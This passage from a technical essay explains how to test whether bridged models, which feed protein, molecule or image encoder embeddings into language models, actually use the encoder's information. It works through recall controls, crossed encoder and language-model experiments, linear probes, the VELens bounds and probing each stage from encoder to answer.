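The most direct way to test for recall is to use proteins whose function biologists established after the language model's training ended. It can't recall those findings, but it may still recognise a protein's family and recall what other members do, so proteins without well-studied relatives make the test stricter. These proteins may also be harder for the encoder, which would lower the score for a different reason. A probe on the same embeddings can check this. If the probe's AUROC drops by 0.02 on the new proteins and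 the bridged model's drops by 0.10, the bridged model was probably relying on recall for the older ones.

When there are too few new proteins, a tester can sort the existing ones by how many papers mention them. The language model should recall more about famous proteins than obscure ones. The encoder may also represent famous proteins better, so the tester again compares the language model's answers with the probe's.

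PersonaQA placed its invented facts in the target's training. This is harder to do with biological facts for a protein encoder, but a tester can put an invented fact in the prompt instead. For example, the tester could state that in this exercise all parvalbumins are "teal" and no other proteins are, then ask whether the protein in the slot is teal. No embedding contains this fact, so if the model answers Yes for parvalbumins and No for other proteins, it must have recognised the family and applied the stated rule.

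Such a result shows that the model can answer from recall, but not that it does so for ordinary questions. To test this, one can state a falsehood about a real property in the prompt, for instance that parvalbumins don't bind calcium, and then ask whether the protein binds calcium. If the answer switches to No for parvalbumins and stays the same for other calcium-binding proteins, the prompt's statement about the name is overriding whatever the embedding conveys. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, since the model may have failed to recognise the family or may have ignored a statement that contradicted its training.

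**Properties that vary within one name.** The within-name test works for any property on which proteins with the same name differ. Besides lineage and length, these could include the metal a protein binds or the temperature at which it unfolds. Mutations allow a finer comparison, because the two sequences can differ by a single amino acid. The test would also work for molecules whose mirror-image forms have different effects, provided the encoder's input distinguishes the forms and the names in the comparison do not.

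**Disagreements between the encoder and the literature.** Most kinases transfer phosphate groups, but some proteins in the family have lost this ability. A language model that recognises a kinase and answers from memory will tend to get these proteins wrong, while the embedding may reflect the missing parts of the active site. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* proposes a similar test for language models, using questions that the target and the verbalizer would answer differently.

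For a bridged model, the tester can find such cases by running a linear probe on the embeddings and asking the language model the same question with the protein's true name but no embedding. Suppose the two confidently disagree about 100 of 1,000 proteins. If the bridged model agrees with the probe on 80 of those, its answers mostly follow the embedding. If it agrees with the name-only answers on 80, they mostly follow the language model's memory. The tester should fit the probe on other proteins and choose a question that the connector was not trained to answer.

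## Changing the encoder and the language model one at a time

The tests so far keep the same encoder and language model and change what passes between them. A tester can also replace either model and ask the same questions again. If Kimi replaces Gemma, the embeddings stay the same, so a higher score can't be due to the encoder. If a larger protein encoder replaces a smaller one and the score rises, the smaller encoder was limiting the answers.

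### The crossed design

The full version trains a separate connector for every pairing of several encoders with several language models. Each pair gets the same amount of connector training and answers the same questions about the same objects. Golkar and colleagues did this with three encoders and three language models for proteins, and again for molecules, so they needed eighteen connectors.

Changing one model at a time is useful only if the scores for each pair of encoder and language model are published. Zhuang and colleagues attached several text encoders to several language models, but their main chart averages over both, so it can't show which model made a difference. For molecules and time series, they used only one encoder per task.

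Replacing a model also changes the connector, because larger models usually have longer vectors and so need larger connector matrices. To check whether a larger encoder helps only because its embedding is longer, a tester can shorten that embedding to match the smaller encoder's, keeping the directions in which it varies most. If the larger encoder still does better, length alone probably doesn't explain the gain. A lost gain is weaker evidence that length does explain it, because shortening the embedding may also discard useful information.

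### Splitting a gain between two models

Suppose a tester asks whether proteins bind magnesium and gets these invented AUROCs.

| | Smaller language model | Larger language model |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller encoder | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Larger encoder | 0.66 | 0.85 |

Replacing both models raises the score by 0.25. The encoder's share of this gain depends on the order of the replacements. If the tester replaces the encoder first, it adds 0.06 and the language model then adds 0.19. If the tester starts with the language model, it adds 0.15 and the encoder then adds 0.10. Averaging over both orders gives

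encoder: (0.06 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.08

language model: (0.19 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.17.

The two shares add up to 0.25. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide a joint gain among the people who produced it.

The order matters because the two contributions interact. The larger encoder is worth 0.04 more with the larger language model than with the smaller one:

0.85 − 0.75 − 0.66 + 0.60 = 0.04.

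Averaging splits this 0.04 equally between the two models, although neither would have produced any of it alone. The equal split is a convention, so it is best to publish all four scores with it.

The split describes the benefit of two particular replacements, not how much of the knowledge behind the answers each model holds. It also leaves out the 0.60 that the smallest pair already achieves. Treating each model as present or absent would divide the best pair's whole advantage over guessing, 0.35, equally between the two models, whatever they had learned. This is because the language model scores 0.5 without an embedding, and the encoder can't answer at all without a language model.

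Whether there is an interaction can also depend on the scale. Suppose the two smaller models together score an AUROC of 0.80, replacing either with a larger one gives 0.90, and replacing both gives 0.95. The second replacement adds half as much AUROC as the first, so there is an interaction on that scale. But each replacement halves the share of wrongly ordered pairs, from 20% to 10% to 5%, so there is no interaction in the proportion of errors removed. In the magnesium example, the interaction appears on both scales, since the larger encoder removes 15% of the errors with the smaller language model and 40% with the larger one.

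Interactions are hard to measure precisely. If each of the four scores has an independent standard error of 0.02, the encoder's share of 0.08 also has a standard error of 0.02, but the interaction has a standard error of 0.04, as large as the interaction itself. Using the same proteins for every pair helps, because a protein that is hard for one pair tends to be hard for the others, but it doesn't remove the variation between training runs.

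### When the best encoder depends on the language model

The largest crossed experiment with images comes from Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They paired each of 70 vision encoders with three small language models and tested all 210 combinations on eleven benchmarks. The table shows average scores for four of the encoders.

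| Vision encoder (image size in pixels) | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 | SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2 ViT-G/16 (384) | 54.3 | 54.6 | 43.0 |
| MetaCLIP 2 ViT-G/14 (378) | 52.6 | 47.1 | 45.9 |
| SigLIP2 ViT-L/16 (384) | 53.0 | 52.6 | 45.9 |
| SigLIP2 ViT-L/16 (512) | 54.5 | 39.2 | 35.8 |

The first encoder beats MetaCLIP 2 by more than seven points with Qwen3 but loses to it by about three with SmolLM2. Someone who had tested only one of these language models would have been wrong about which encoder works better with the other.

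The reversal in the last two rows seems most likely to come from a failed training run rather than from the models themselves. These rows show the same type of encoder at two image sizes. On a test of reading text in pictures, the larger size raised the score from 41.5 to 45.5 with Qwen2.5 but lowered it from 45.2 to 12.1 with Qwen3. Both language models received vectors from the same frozen encoder, so the detail needed to read the text was available to both. Mai and colleagues similarly found that a stitch could fail because its training got stuck. Repeating the run with a different random start would settle whether that happened here. Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned the language models, so their scores show which pairs train well together. That may differ from what a frozen language model can use.

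Linear probes on the vision encoders predicted the ranking of the finished systems only moderately well, with rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.59. The researchers' own measure, which reached 0.82 to 0.90, checks whether images the encoder places close together have captions the language model also places close together. The difference suggests that an encoder's usefulness depends partly on how its vectors are arranged, not just on what a probe can extract. It doesn't show that the arrangement has to suit one particular language model, since different language models may group the captions in similar ways.

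### Protein properties and mutations

Golkar and colleagues also varied the size of the protein encoder, attaching versions of ESM-C with 300 million to 6 billion parameters to Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Kimi K2.6. On questions about protein properties, scores varied more with the language model than with the size of the encoder. But on questions about mutations, the largest ESM-C clearly helped with all three language models, while a larger language model brought no consistent improvement.

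The mutation result makes sense if the encoder is the bottleneck, since averaging over the protein shrinks a mutation's effect on the embedding. If a harmful and a harmless mutation have nearly the same embedding, even the best language model will struggle to tell them apart. For protein properties, the smaller encoders apparently already separated the proteins fairly well, and the answers depended more on how well the language model could use those differences. This explanation fits the main protein results, where the three encoders scored almost the same with Kimi on trained questions despite their different training.

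The language model may also have made little difference for mutations because the connectors, which were trained on mutation questions, did most of the classification. Repeating the comparison with connectors that were not trained on mutations would test this. The molecule results give some support to the idea that the choice of language model matters less for trained questions. On trained molecule questions, scores varied little between language models and Gemma 3 12B did best, whereas on untrained ones Kimi was well ahead.

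These results may not be due to scale alone, because the language models differ in more than size. Kimi comes from a different company than Gemma, has a different architecture and was trained on different text. That text may have included more biology, or Kimi may handle unfamiliar vectors better for reasons unrelated to its size. The size difference also depends on which parameters are counted. Kimi has 250 times as many parameters as Gemma 3 4B in total, but only eight times as many active for any one token. For comparison, the largest ESM-C has twenty times as many parameters as the smallest. Comparing the two Gemma models avoids most of these problems, and the larger one again did better on trained protein questions.

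The number of training runs also differed. For protein properties, the scores with Gemma are averages of three runs per connector, while those with Kimi, the largest language model, come from one run per connector. There is therefore no estimate of how much repeating the Kimi runs would change the comparison.

A larger language model may not make up for a missing encoder. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) reports training image-and-text models from scratch with and without a vision encoder. The models without one did worse at visual understanding, even when the researchers added as many parameters to the rest of the model as the encoder would have had. These models learned about images throughout training, so a frozen language model would presumably need an encoder even more.

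### Three embeddings of the same protein

In one of their two tests of composition, Golkar and colleagues put three embeddings of the same protein, from MIMIC, ESM-C and PGLM, into one prompt. Each embedding had its own slot and its own connector, and the connectors were trained separately. The table compares the combination with each encoder alone.

| Language model | Trained questions | Untrained questions |
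|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Worse than all three | Worse than all three |
| Gemma 3 12B | Close to the best one | Worse than all three |
| Kimi K2.6 | Better than all three | Better than all three |

The encoders produced the same embeddings in every row, so the combination must have helped Kimi and hurt Gemma 3 4B because of differences in the language models or the connectors fitted to them. Gemma 3 4B may have treated the three slots as three different proteins, or the extra unfamiliar vectors may have disrupted its processing.

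The improvement with Kimi could have come from having more slots rather than more kinds of embedding. To test this, the researchers filled all three slots with copies of one encoder's embedding. On 2,036 proteins, three different embeddings gave a higher average AUROC than the best set of copies, but the researchers describe these comparisons as exploratory. The results of a separate test did not meet the criterion they had set in advance, which required a clear improvement over both the best single embedding and the best set of copies on at least two of three measures.

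Even a reliable improvement wouldn't show that Kimi had done more than add up the evidence from each embedding. To test for that, one could ask the question three times, with one embedding each time, and average the scores. The combined prompt would have to beat this average. Suppose each embedding gives an AUROC of 0.85, the scores of binders and non-binders follow bell curves of equal width, and the errors of the three encoders have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging would then give an AUROC of about 0.90. With a correlation of 0.9, it would give only 0.86. The LIP study doesn't report this baseline.

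Removing one encoder from a combination can give a misleading measure of its contribution. *Investigating Redundancy in Multimodal Large Language Models with Multiple Vision Encoders* (2025) reports tests of a system with four vision encoders. On general questions, the system scored 66.5 with all four, 65.7 without CLIP, and only 11.0 without ConvNeXt. With all four removed, it scored 25.6. The system evidently depended on ConvNeXt, and without it the other three encoders' vectors lowered the score below what the system got with no encoders. The small drop without CLIP doesn't mean that CLIP's vectors held little information about the images, since the system may not have needed to use them.

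### Reactions between a protein and a compound

The other composition test uses the swapped pairs described earlier. The system must judge whether a compound takes part in a reaction that a protein catalyses. A system that scores the compound and the protein separately gets exactly two of the four comparisons in each group right. None of the proteins had appeared in the connectors' training, but some of the compounds had.

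| Encoders, connectors and language model | New molecules | Familiar molecules |
|---|---|---|
| ESM-C 600M and ChemFM 1B, one-token linear connectors, Kimi | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| ESM-C 6B and ChemFM 3B, four-token MLP connectors, Kimi | 0.75 | 0.80 |

With the smaller encoders and linear connectors, Gemma 3 4B was close to chance and Gemma 3 12B scored between it and Kimi.

Neither ESM-C nor ChemFM was trained on which proteins act on which molecules, and each connector received embeddings from only one domain. Only the language model receives information about both the protein and the molecule, so the comparison must happen there.

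But the facts used in the comparison may come from the protein connector, which trained on descriptions of catalytic activity. These often name the compounds in a reaction, so the connector could have learned that a family of proteins uses ATP, a molecule that carries energy in cells, and conveyed this for a new member of the family. Kimi would then only have to detect that the molecule in the other slot resembled ATP. Golkar and colleagues excluded reactions stated in the connector's training descriptions, but descriptions of related proteins could still have helped in this way. Retraining the connector without any text on catalytic activity would show how much of the biochemistry Kimi can supply.

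The comparison could also be quite crude. If one protein acts on fats and the other on sugars, matching those broad categories is enough to get all four comparisons right. A system that did this for 14% of the groups and guessed on the rest would score

0.14 + 0.86 × 0.5 = 0.57.

To reach 0.75, it would need to get half the groups right this way. Forming groups from two reactions of the same broad type would remove this shortcut.

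The improvement from 0.57 to 0.75 can't be divided between the encoders and the connectors, as it could in the magnesium example, because both encoders and the connector type changed together. That would require measurements for the larger encoders with linear connectors and the smaller encoders with MLPs, which are missing. Kimi stayed the same, so 0.57 was not the highest score it could reach. A language model may have learned which compounds a protein acts on and still fail the test because the embeddings or the connectors carry too little information about the protein and the compound.

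### Abilities that appear only with a stronger language model

Suppose a company claims that its protein model understands metabolism, citing a bridged model built on it that can match enzymes with compounds. If the same embeddings give chance results with a small language model and good results with a large one, the company is giving the encoder too much credit. The encoder supplies something necessary, since the answers would be no better than guesses without it, but the full ability comes from combining it with the large language model.

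The small language model may have been too weak to extract information that the encoder's embeddings already contained. *Downscaling Intelligence* (Endo and Yeung-Levy, 2025) supports this explanation with results on images. The study combined the same vision encoder, SigLIP, with four sizes of the language model Qwen3. Shrinking the language model from 8 billion parameters to 0.6 billion lowered performance most on visual tasks, rather than on questions that require general knowledge. Performance fell by 48% on locating objects in a picture and by 38% on one test of judging which images look alike.

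Endo and Yeung-Levy then separated seeing from reasoning by having one model describe what was relevant in the picture and another answer the question from that description. Shrinking only the language model in the describing model lowered accuracy by an average of 0.15 on familiar kinds of task and 0.07 on a new benchmark. Extra training on image captions recovered some of the loss without a larger language model, so size was not the only obstacle. But they fine-tuned the vision encoder along with everything else, so the systems started with the same encoder and probably ended with slightly different ones.

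The gap between linear probes and Kimi on untrained protein questions also suggests that even a large language model can leave information unused. A poor score with a small language model is therefore weak evidence against the encoder.

For a property of a single protein, a linear probe can largely settle the dispute, because its score doesn't depend on the language model. Suppose a bridged model scores 0.55 with a small language model and 0.85 with a large one. If a probe on the same embeddings scores 0.90, the encoder had made the property accessible and the small language model failed to report it. If the probe scores only 0.60, the large language model probably inferred the answer from other information in the embedding, using what it learned in training or its nonlinear layers.

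A probe is less helpful for reactions between proteins and compounds. A probe on the protein's embedding alone can't answer a question about two objects. One could train a probe on both embeddings, for example

p = σ(e_Pᵀ M e_C + b),

where e_P and e_C are the embeddings of the protein and the compound, and M is a learned matrix. But M would learn from labelled reactions which proteins go with which compounds. A high score would show that the two embeddings describe their own objects well enough for the relation to be learned. It would not show that either encoder had already learned it.

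## Wrong answers when the encoder holds the right one

A language model can give wrong answers about a property that is easily accessible in the encoder's output. Most of the evidence comes from vision-language models, where researchers have compared the final answers with the results of probes on the encoder, after the connector and inside the language model. The language model in these systems is usually fine-tuned, so its failures may differ from those of a frozen one.

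### Probes that succeed where answers fail

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared open vision-language models with a direct readout of their vision encoders. The six tasks depended on looking rather than on general knowledge, such as judging depth or picking which of four marked points corresponds to a reference point. The models did much worse than their own encoders, and their accuracy was often close to chance.

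Fu and colleagues probed the image vectors at every layer of the model and got about the same accuracy as from the vision encoder itself, so the information was not lost along the way. Training a soft prompt of one, five or ten vectors for the task helped only a little, so the wording of the questions was not the main problem either. The project page for *Hidden in plain sight* also reports a test in which the researchers fine-tuned the encoder, the connector and the language model separately. Fine-tuning the language model improved the answers most, and they concluded that it was the bottleneck. The probe scores are better evidence for that conclusion, because the language model is usually by far the largest of the three parts and may also have had the most room to learn the tasks from the training labels.

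In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the averaged output of each stage (the encoder, the connector and the language model), then scored the written answer. The table shows their results for LLaVA-1.5 with a 7-billion-parameter language model. Guessing would score about 7% on the first three tasks and 25% on the last two.

| Task | Probe on encoder | Probe after connector | Probe on language model's output | Written answer |
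|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 96.8% | 95.8% | 91.1% | 90.2% |
| Dog breeds | 91.9% | 88.7% | 25.9% | 19.9% |
| Bird species | 92.2% | 87.3% | 34.1% | 34.6% |
| Counting one to four objects | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| Left, right, above or below | 50.2% | 51.0% | 61.0% | 63.0% |

The probe shows that the encoder separates dog breeds very well, though someone who saw only the written answers would think it could barely tell a beagle from a boxer. Part of the gap arises because the probe was trained on labelled pictures of the same breeds, while the language model had only a list of names to choose from. But the probe on the language model's output had the same labels and scored only 25.9%, so most of the accessible information about breed was lost somewhere between the connector and that output.

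Chandhok and colleagues suspect the cause is the fine-tuning data, in which only 0.17% of the examples concerned dog breeds. A larger language model only partly closed the gap. With the related model LLaVA-NEXT, the accuracy of written answers about breeds rose from 31.0% at 7 billion parameters to 49.4% at 34 billion, while the encoder probe's accuracy stayed near 91%.

InstructBLIP, another model in the same study, failed at a later point. On everyday objects, a linear probe on its language model's output scored 95.0%, but its written answers were right only 70.0% of the time. The model therefore sometimes wrote a wrong answer even when the probe could read the right one from the output.

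Genpei Zhang looked for a similar gap in the experiment where blurring the relevant part of a picture often left the answer unchanged. He took 83 examples in which the blur hardly affected the model Qwen3-VL-8B and fitted probes to the encoders of six models. The probes told blurred pictures from clean ones with 72% to 79% accuracy, but the models' most likely next word changed in only 2% to 11% of the examples. Zhang subtracted the second figure from the first and reported a gap of at least 65 points for every model.

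That gap is less impressive than it looks, because a probe that had learned nothing would score 50% and a model that ignored the blur would score 0%. Even an encoder that didn't register the blur would therefore produce a gap of 50 points. The probe also detects blur, and a blurred image may still show the answer to the question. Lower sensitivity doesn't always go with more errors, either. On one benchmark, Qwen3-VL-8B got 10.5% of the least sensitive fifth of examples wrong and none of the most sensitive fifth, but on another it got 15% of the least sensitive fifth wrong and 25% of the most sensitive.

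### Separating missing evidence from unused evidence

Probe scores show that encoders often hold more information than the answers suggest, but they don't show how many wrong answers come from failing to use that information. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate this number in *Encoded but Unused*. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in 6,074 crowded photographs, for instance the colour of a traffic light. The prompt listed the possible answers, which were 11 colours, 15 materials or 5 shapes.

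For each wrong answer, let φ = 1 if the model's internal states contain enough evidence for the right answer, and φ = 0 if they don't. The researchers want to know

μ = P(φ = 1 | the answer is wrong),

the share of errors that occur even though the evidence is there. They call these utilisation failures and the rest representation failures. The first group includes errors in which the language model ignored the evidence and errors in which it misread it.

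Nobody can observe φ directly, so a probe called VELens estimates it from the positions inside the language model that hold the image. At each layer, VELens uses a technique known as the logit lens, which applies the language model's final scoring step to the state at each of these positions and ranks every token in the vocabulary. For a question whose right answer is "yellow", VELens looks up four forms of each colour word, with and without a capital letter or a leading space, so the ten other colours supply 40 competing tokens. If the highest-ranked form of "yellow" ranks above 36 of them, the position scores 36/40, or 0.9. VELens averages these scores over the positions inside the object's box within each layer. A logistic regression then combines the layer averages to predict whether the evidence for "yellow" is present.

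A second probe tests whether the model has located the object, and the evidence counts as present only if both probes are positive. The best combination of the two had an AUROC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen. The evidence appeared at different depths in the two models. Depth also varied within Qwen, where evidence about material was already strong in the early layers but evidence about colour rose sharply near the end. A tester who probes a single layer could therefore easily miss the evidence.

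Veikherman and colleagues estimate that the evidence was present in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. These are the raw shares of errors in which the probes detected the evidence, and the probes themselves make mistakes.

### Bounds for an imperfect probe

To allow for those mistakes, the researchers edited the pictures in two ways that left the right answer unchanged. One edit added noise to the object, making the evidence weaker, and the other blurred everything around the object, making it stand out. They then ran the same probe on the edited pictures. Among the questions that the model originally got wrong, let

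- d be the share in which the probe detects the evidence in the original picture,
- n₋ be the share in which it fails to detect the evidence after the noise,
- d₊ be the share in which it detects the evidence after the highlighting.

The true share of errors with the evidence present then satisfies

1 − (1 − d)/n₋ ≤ μ ≤ d/d₊.

The lower bound comes from counting the errors in which the probe finds nothing. Some of these have evidence that the probe missed, and others have none. If r is the chance that the probe finds nothing when there is nothing to find, the errors without evidence contribute (1 − μ)r to the count, so

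1 − d ≥ (1 − μ)r.

r is unknown, but if it is at least n₋, substituting n₋ for r and rearranging gives the lower bound. The upper bound follows similarly. If s is the chance that the probe detects evidence that is present, then d ≥ μs. So if s is at least d₊, μ is at most d/d₊.

Both bounds therefore rest on an assumption, which the researchers call probe dominance, that r ≥ n₋ and s ≥ d₊. The idea is that noise removes only some of the evidence, so the probe should find nothing at least as often when the evidence is really absent. Likewise, highlighting doesn't guarantee that the evidence is present, so the probe should do at least as well when the evidence really is present.

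Take invented rates in which the probe detects the evidence in 70% of errors, fails to detect it in 80% after the noise, and detects it in 90% after the highlighting. The lower bound is

1 − 0.30/0.80 = 0.625,

and the upper bound is

0.70/0.90 ≈ 0.778.

So between 62.5% and 77.8% of the errors occurred with the evidence present, if the assumption holds.

For the real models, the lower bounds are 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. The upper bounds are less useful, because highlighting hardly changed the probe's verdicts. For LLaVA, it raised detection only from 86.5% to 88.8%. (The paper gives the starting figure as 86.5% here and 84.4% in its main result.)

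The assumption could fail in either direction. Noise might push the model's states so far from normal that the probe finds nothing for that reason alone, in which case n₋ would be larger than r and the lower bound would be too high. Highlighting might make evidence easier to detect than in ordinary pictures that contain it, which would make the upper bound too low. When Chandhok and colleagues blurred the background of their pictures, the probe on LLaVA-NEXT's encoder improved from 77.5% to 87.8%.

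The claim that most errors involve unused evidence can hold even if the assumption partly fails. The published figures imply that n₋ was about 0.69 for LLaVA and 0.77 for Qwen. If r were only 0.5, meaning that the probe wrongly found evidence in half the cases without any, the lower bound would drop to 69% for LLaVA and 40% for Qwen. The claim holds for LLaVA unless the probe is wrong in more than about 69% of the cases without evidence, but for Qwen the limit is only 40%.

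False detections could come from the language model's memory. If a picture shows a banana, the encoder may convey only "banana", and the language model's early layers may add "yellow" at the image positions. The probe would then find evidence for the right colour even though the encoder had conveyed nothing about colour. Repeating the test with objects in unusual colours would show how often this happens. The labels also make it less clear which answers are wrong. The researchers count beige as white, so a model that calls a beige sofa brown is marked wrong, and its internal states may well support white too.

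### Testing whether the evidence was usable

If the evidence is present but unused, helping the model use it should correct some answers. Veikherman and colleagues tried this by increasing the attention from every word of the question to the image positions inside the object's box, at every layer. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had detected evidence and 12% of the others, but it also made 4.7% of the right answers wrong. The higher correction rate in the first group supports their way of dividing the errors, though three-quarters of these supposedly correctable errors remained. The 12% may include errors in which the probe missed the evidence, as well as lucky changes from one listed option to another.

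In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion from attention alone. They found that the deeper layers of vision-language models often attend to the right part of the picture even when the answer is wrong, and that highlighting those parts improved accuracy without any training. Attention to the right place is weaker evidence than a successful probe, because the state there may still favour the wrong answer.

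VELens reads image positions inside the language model, not the encoder itself. These positions come before the question, so their states can't depend on it, and anything they contain about the particular picture must have come through the encoder. If VELens detects evidence there that the language model didn't simply recall, that is a sign the encoder captured it. A failure to detect evidence is harder to interpret, because the encoder may have lacked it, the connector may have dropped it, or the language model may hold it in a form that the logit lens can't translate into words. So the remaining 15.6% of LLaVA's errors can't all be attributed to the encoder.

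The method suits questions whose answer is visible in one place. Veikherman and colleagues point out that when a model is asked which company made a car, a wrong answer could also come from missing knowledge in the language model, so the two-way split no longer covers every cause. Many questions about proteins also depend on the language model's knowledge. If a bridged model wrongly says that a parvalbumin can't cause allergies, the embedding may have clearly identified the protein while the language model failed to recall that it can.

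Such recall can fail even when the language model knows the fact. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues report that many vision-language models recall facts less well than the language models they are built on. They argue that to answer from a picture, the model must first represent the thing shown and then recall facts about it. If the first step takes up many of the language model's layers, few may be left for the second.

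### When the language model makes up for weak features

Conversely, language models can report more than is easy to read from the encoder's output. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* by damaging the encoder. They used several models with the same 24-layer CLIP vision encoder, including LLaVA-1.5 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The models had to identify parts of animals and people, such as a cat's ear, in 567 pictures. This depends on combining information across the picture, because a patch of fur is hard to identify without its surroundings.

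They measured success with the logit lens. For a part label that ranks in place k among the V tokens of the vocabulary, the score is about

1 − log k / log V.

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the right word scores 1 if it ranks first and about 0.80 if it ranks eighth. The undamaged models averaged about 0.8 or higher, so the right word was usually near the top but not always first.

Takishita and colleagues then blocked the exchange of information between the patches that show the part and the rest of the picture. Blocking it only in the language model lowered the scores slightly, while blocking it in both the encoder and the language model made them fall sharply. When they blocked it only in the encoder, the scores recovered most of the way, because the language model combined the patches itself. The right word also rose in the ranking at later layers than usual, as one would expect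 if the language model first had to do work that the encoder normally does.

How much the language model could recover depended on which model it was and which encoder layers were blocked. With the last six layers blocked, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA did about as well as with none blocked, while the 7-billion version and another model of that size did clearly worse. Blocking the last 18 layers hurt almost as much as blocking all 24, so leaving the first six intact brought almost no benefit. The exchange that the language model couldn't replace therefore seems to happen in the middle layers, although Takishita and colleagues conclude that the first six layers extract basic visual features that the language model can't rebuild.

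This compensation is consistent with the rule that processing can't add information about the input. The language model still received all the patches and made the information in them easier to use. A bridged model that receives a single averaged vector for a protein has no separate patches to combine, so there is much less to rebuild. A frozen language model also hasn't been trained to do this rebuilding. Compensation should therefore be weaker in a system like the LIP study's than in LLaVA.

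The experiment also shows how much it matters which model reads the vision encoder's output. CLIP's own text encoder was far worse at identifying the parts than LLaVA, which used the same vision encoder. A test with only the text encoder would suggest that the vision encoder captures little about ears and tails.

### When the encoder or the input is the limit

Sometimes the encoder is at fault, but this is hard to establish. In tests by Chandhok and colleagues, probes on the encoder did worst at telling whether one object was left of, right of, above or below another, scoring about 50%. They conclude that the encoder loses this information, and note that few of the captions used to train such encoders describe positions.

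Their own results count against this conclusion. LLaVA-1.5 answered 63% of the same questions correctly, and 74% with the 13-billion-parameter language model, while the language model without any picture got 25.6%. Any information about a particular picture that shaped the answers had to pass through the encoder, so the encoder's vectors must have held more than the probe found. The probe probably missed it because it read the mean of all the patches, which blurs where things are, while the language model received the patches separately. A probe on separate patches would be a fairer test.

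Vision-language models have also lagged well behind specialised vision models at estimating distances in pictures. *DepthLM* reports that fine-tuning on text answers, with labels for only a few points, produced strong results without changing the architecture. This suggests that the gap isn't due to encoders lacking depth information. The researchers attribute it to two other problems. The model has to work out which point the question refers to, and it doesn't know the camera's properties. A nearby object taken with a wide lens can look the same as a distant one taken with a long lens. If the picture doesn't determine the distance, no encoder can supply it without other information.

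A protein's sequence can also lack the information needed for an answer, since whether the protein is active may depend on conditions in the cell. For properties that the sequence does determine, the best sign that the encoder is the limit is that a better encoder improves the answers and a better language model doesn't, as happened with mutations in the LIP study.

### Tracing a wrong answer stage by stage

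A tester who gets poor answers about DNA binding can look for the cause by probing each stage from the encoder to the answer. The probes should all use the same proteins, the same train-test split, and the same search over penalties. The scores below are invented.

| Stage | What to read | AUROC | What a low score or a drop suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | The embedding | 0.94 | The encoder hasn't made the property accessible, or averaging has hidden it |
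| After the connector | All the vectors that the connector writes, joined end to end | 0.93 | The connector has dropped the property or made it faint |
| Language model, at the slot | The slot's state after the last injection | 0.90 | Mixing or later layers have covered the property up |
| Language model, at the answer position | The state from which the model predicts Yes or No | 0.71 | Attention has not carried the property from the slot to the answer |
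| Answer | log p(Yes) − log p(No) | 0.58 | The model hasn't connected the property with the right word |

If a probe scores low on the encoder, the tester should try another layer, a nonlinear probe, or separate vectors for each amino acid before concluding that the encoder lacks the property. If the score is high, as in this example, the language model's poor answers are not evidence that the encoder lacks it.

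If the property is much harder to recover after the connector than before it, this suggests that training never rewarded the connector for keeping it. An earlier version of the connector, saved after alignment but before any training on answers, may still pass the property on.

In the example, the largest drop is inside the language model, between the slot and the answer position. The tester could increase attention to the slot, as Veikherman and colleagues did with image regions, and repeat the test with shuffled embeddings. Probing several layers is safer than probing one, because information that is easy to read in one layer can be hard to read in the next.

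The tester should check how the model's scores for "Yes" rank the proteins, as well as the words it writes. If the model writes "No" for every protein but consistently scores "Yes" higher for binders than for non-binders, only its threshold for answering "Yes" is wrong. If the ranking is also poor, but a probe at the answer position separates the two groups well, the model has the same kind of problem as InstructBLIP. Rewording the question or adding a few worked examples may then help.

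The differences in the table, 0.01 for the connector and 0.35 for the language model, do not measure how much information each one lost. Suppose the connector is an invertible linear map that divides the direction for DNA binding by 1,000 and leaves the other directions unchanged. No information is lost, because multiplying that direction by 1,000 restores the original embedding. But a linear probe now needs a weight 1,000 times larger to read the property, and the usual penalty on large weights may stop it from using one. The score could then fall almost to 0.5 even though all the information is still there.

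Probe scores can also rise from one stage to the next, even though the amount of information about the input can't. On the questions about left, right, above and below, InstructBLIP's probe score rose from 50.4% on the encoder to 57.0% after the connector, because the connector had rearranged the encoder's output so that an averaged, linear probe could extract more from it. The comparison in the last row of the table may be unfair, because only the probes are certain to have been trained on labelled examples of DNA binding. Using the same labels to fit a small correction to the language model's answers would make it fairer.

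## Judging published protein, DNA and chemistry systems

Most people who read about a bridged model can't run their own controls on it. They can still look for answers to five questions, either in the developers' paper or in later tests by others:

1. Was the language model frozen? If not, it may have learned answers during training.
2. Did the prompt also describe the object in text, for example with an amino-acid sequence, a molecular formula or a gene name? If so, the language model may not need the embedding.
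3. Did anyone remove or replace the encoder's output and measure the effect?
4. How different were the test objects from the training objects?
5. Does the score reward correct facts, or wording that resembles a reference?

The third question matters most because a good ablation (a run with one part removed or replaced) can settle doubts from the first two.

### Systems that also receive a description in words

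*When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?* (Fang, Fesser and colleagues, 2026) tested six published systems for DNA, proteins and cells. Its main test scrambled the order of the letters in each sequence, computed a new embedding, and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. The table shows results for three of the systems. The first two rows give accuracy. The third gives F_max, which combines the share of listed functions that are correct with the share of correct functions that are listed. Its maximum is 1.

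| System and task | Encoder | Text about the object | Original sequence | Scrambled sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatNT, finding splice donors in DNA | Nucleotide Transformer | None | 98.8% | 50.2% |
| BioReason, naming a disease from a DNA change | Evo2 | Chromosome, gene and pathway | 84.7% | 84.7% |
| BioReason-Pro, listing a protein's functions | ESM3 | Predicted functions, family and organism | 0.855 | 0.856 |

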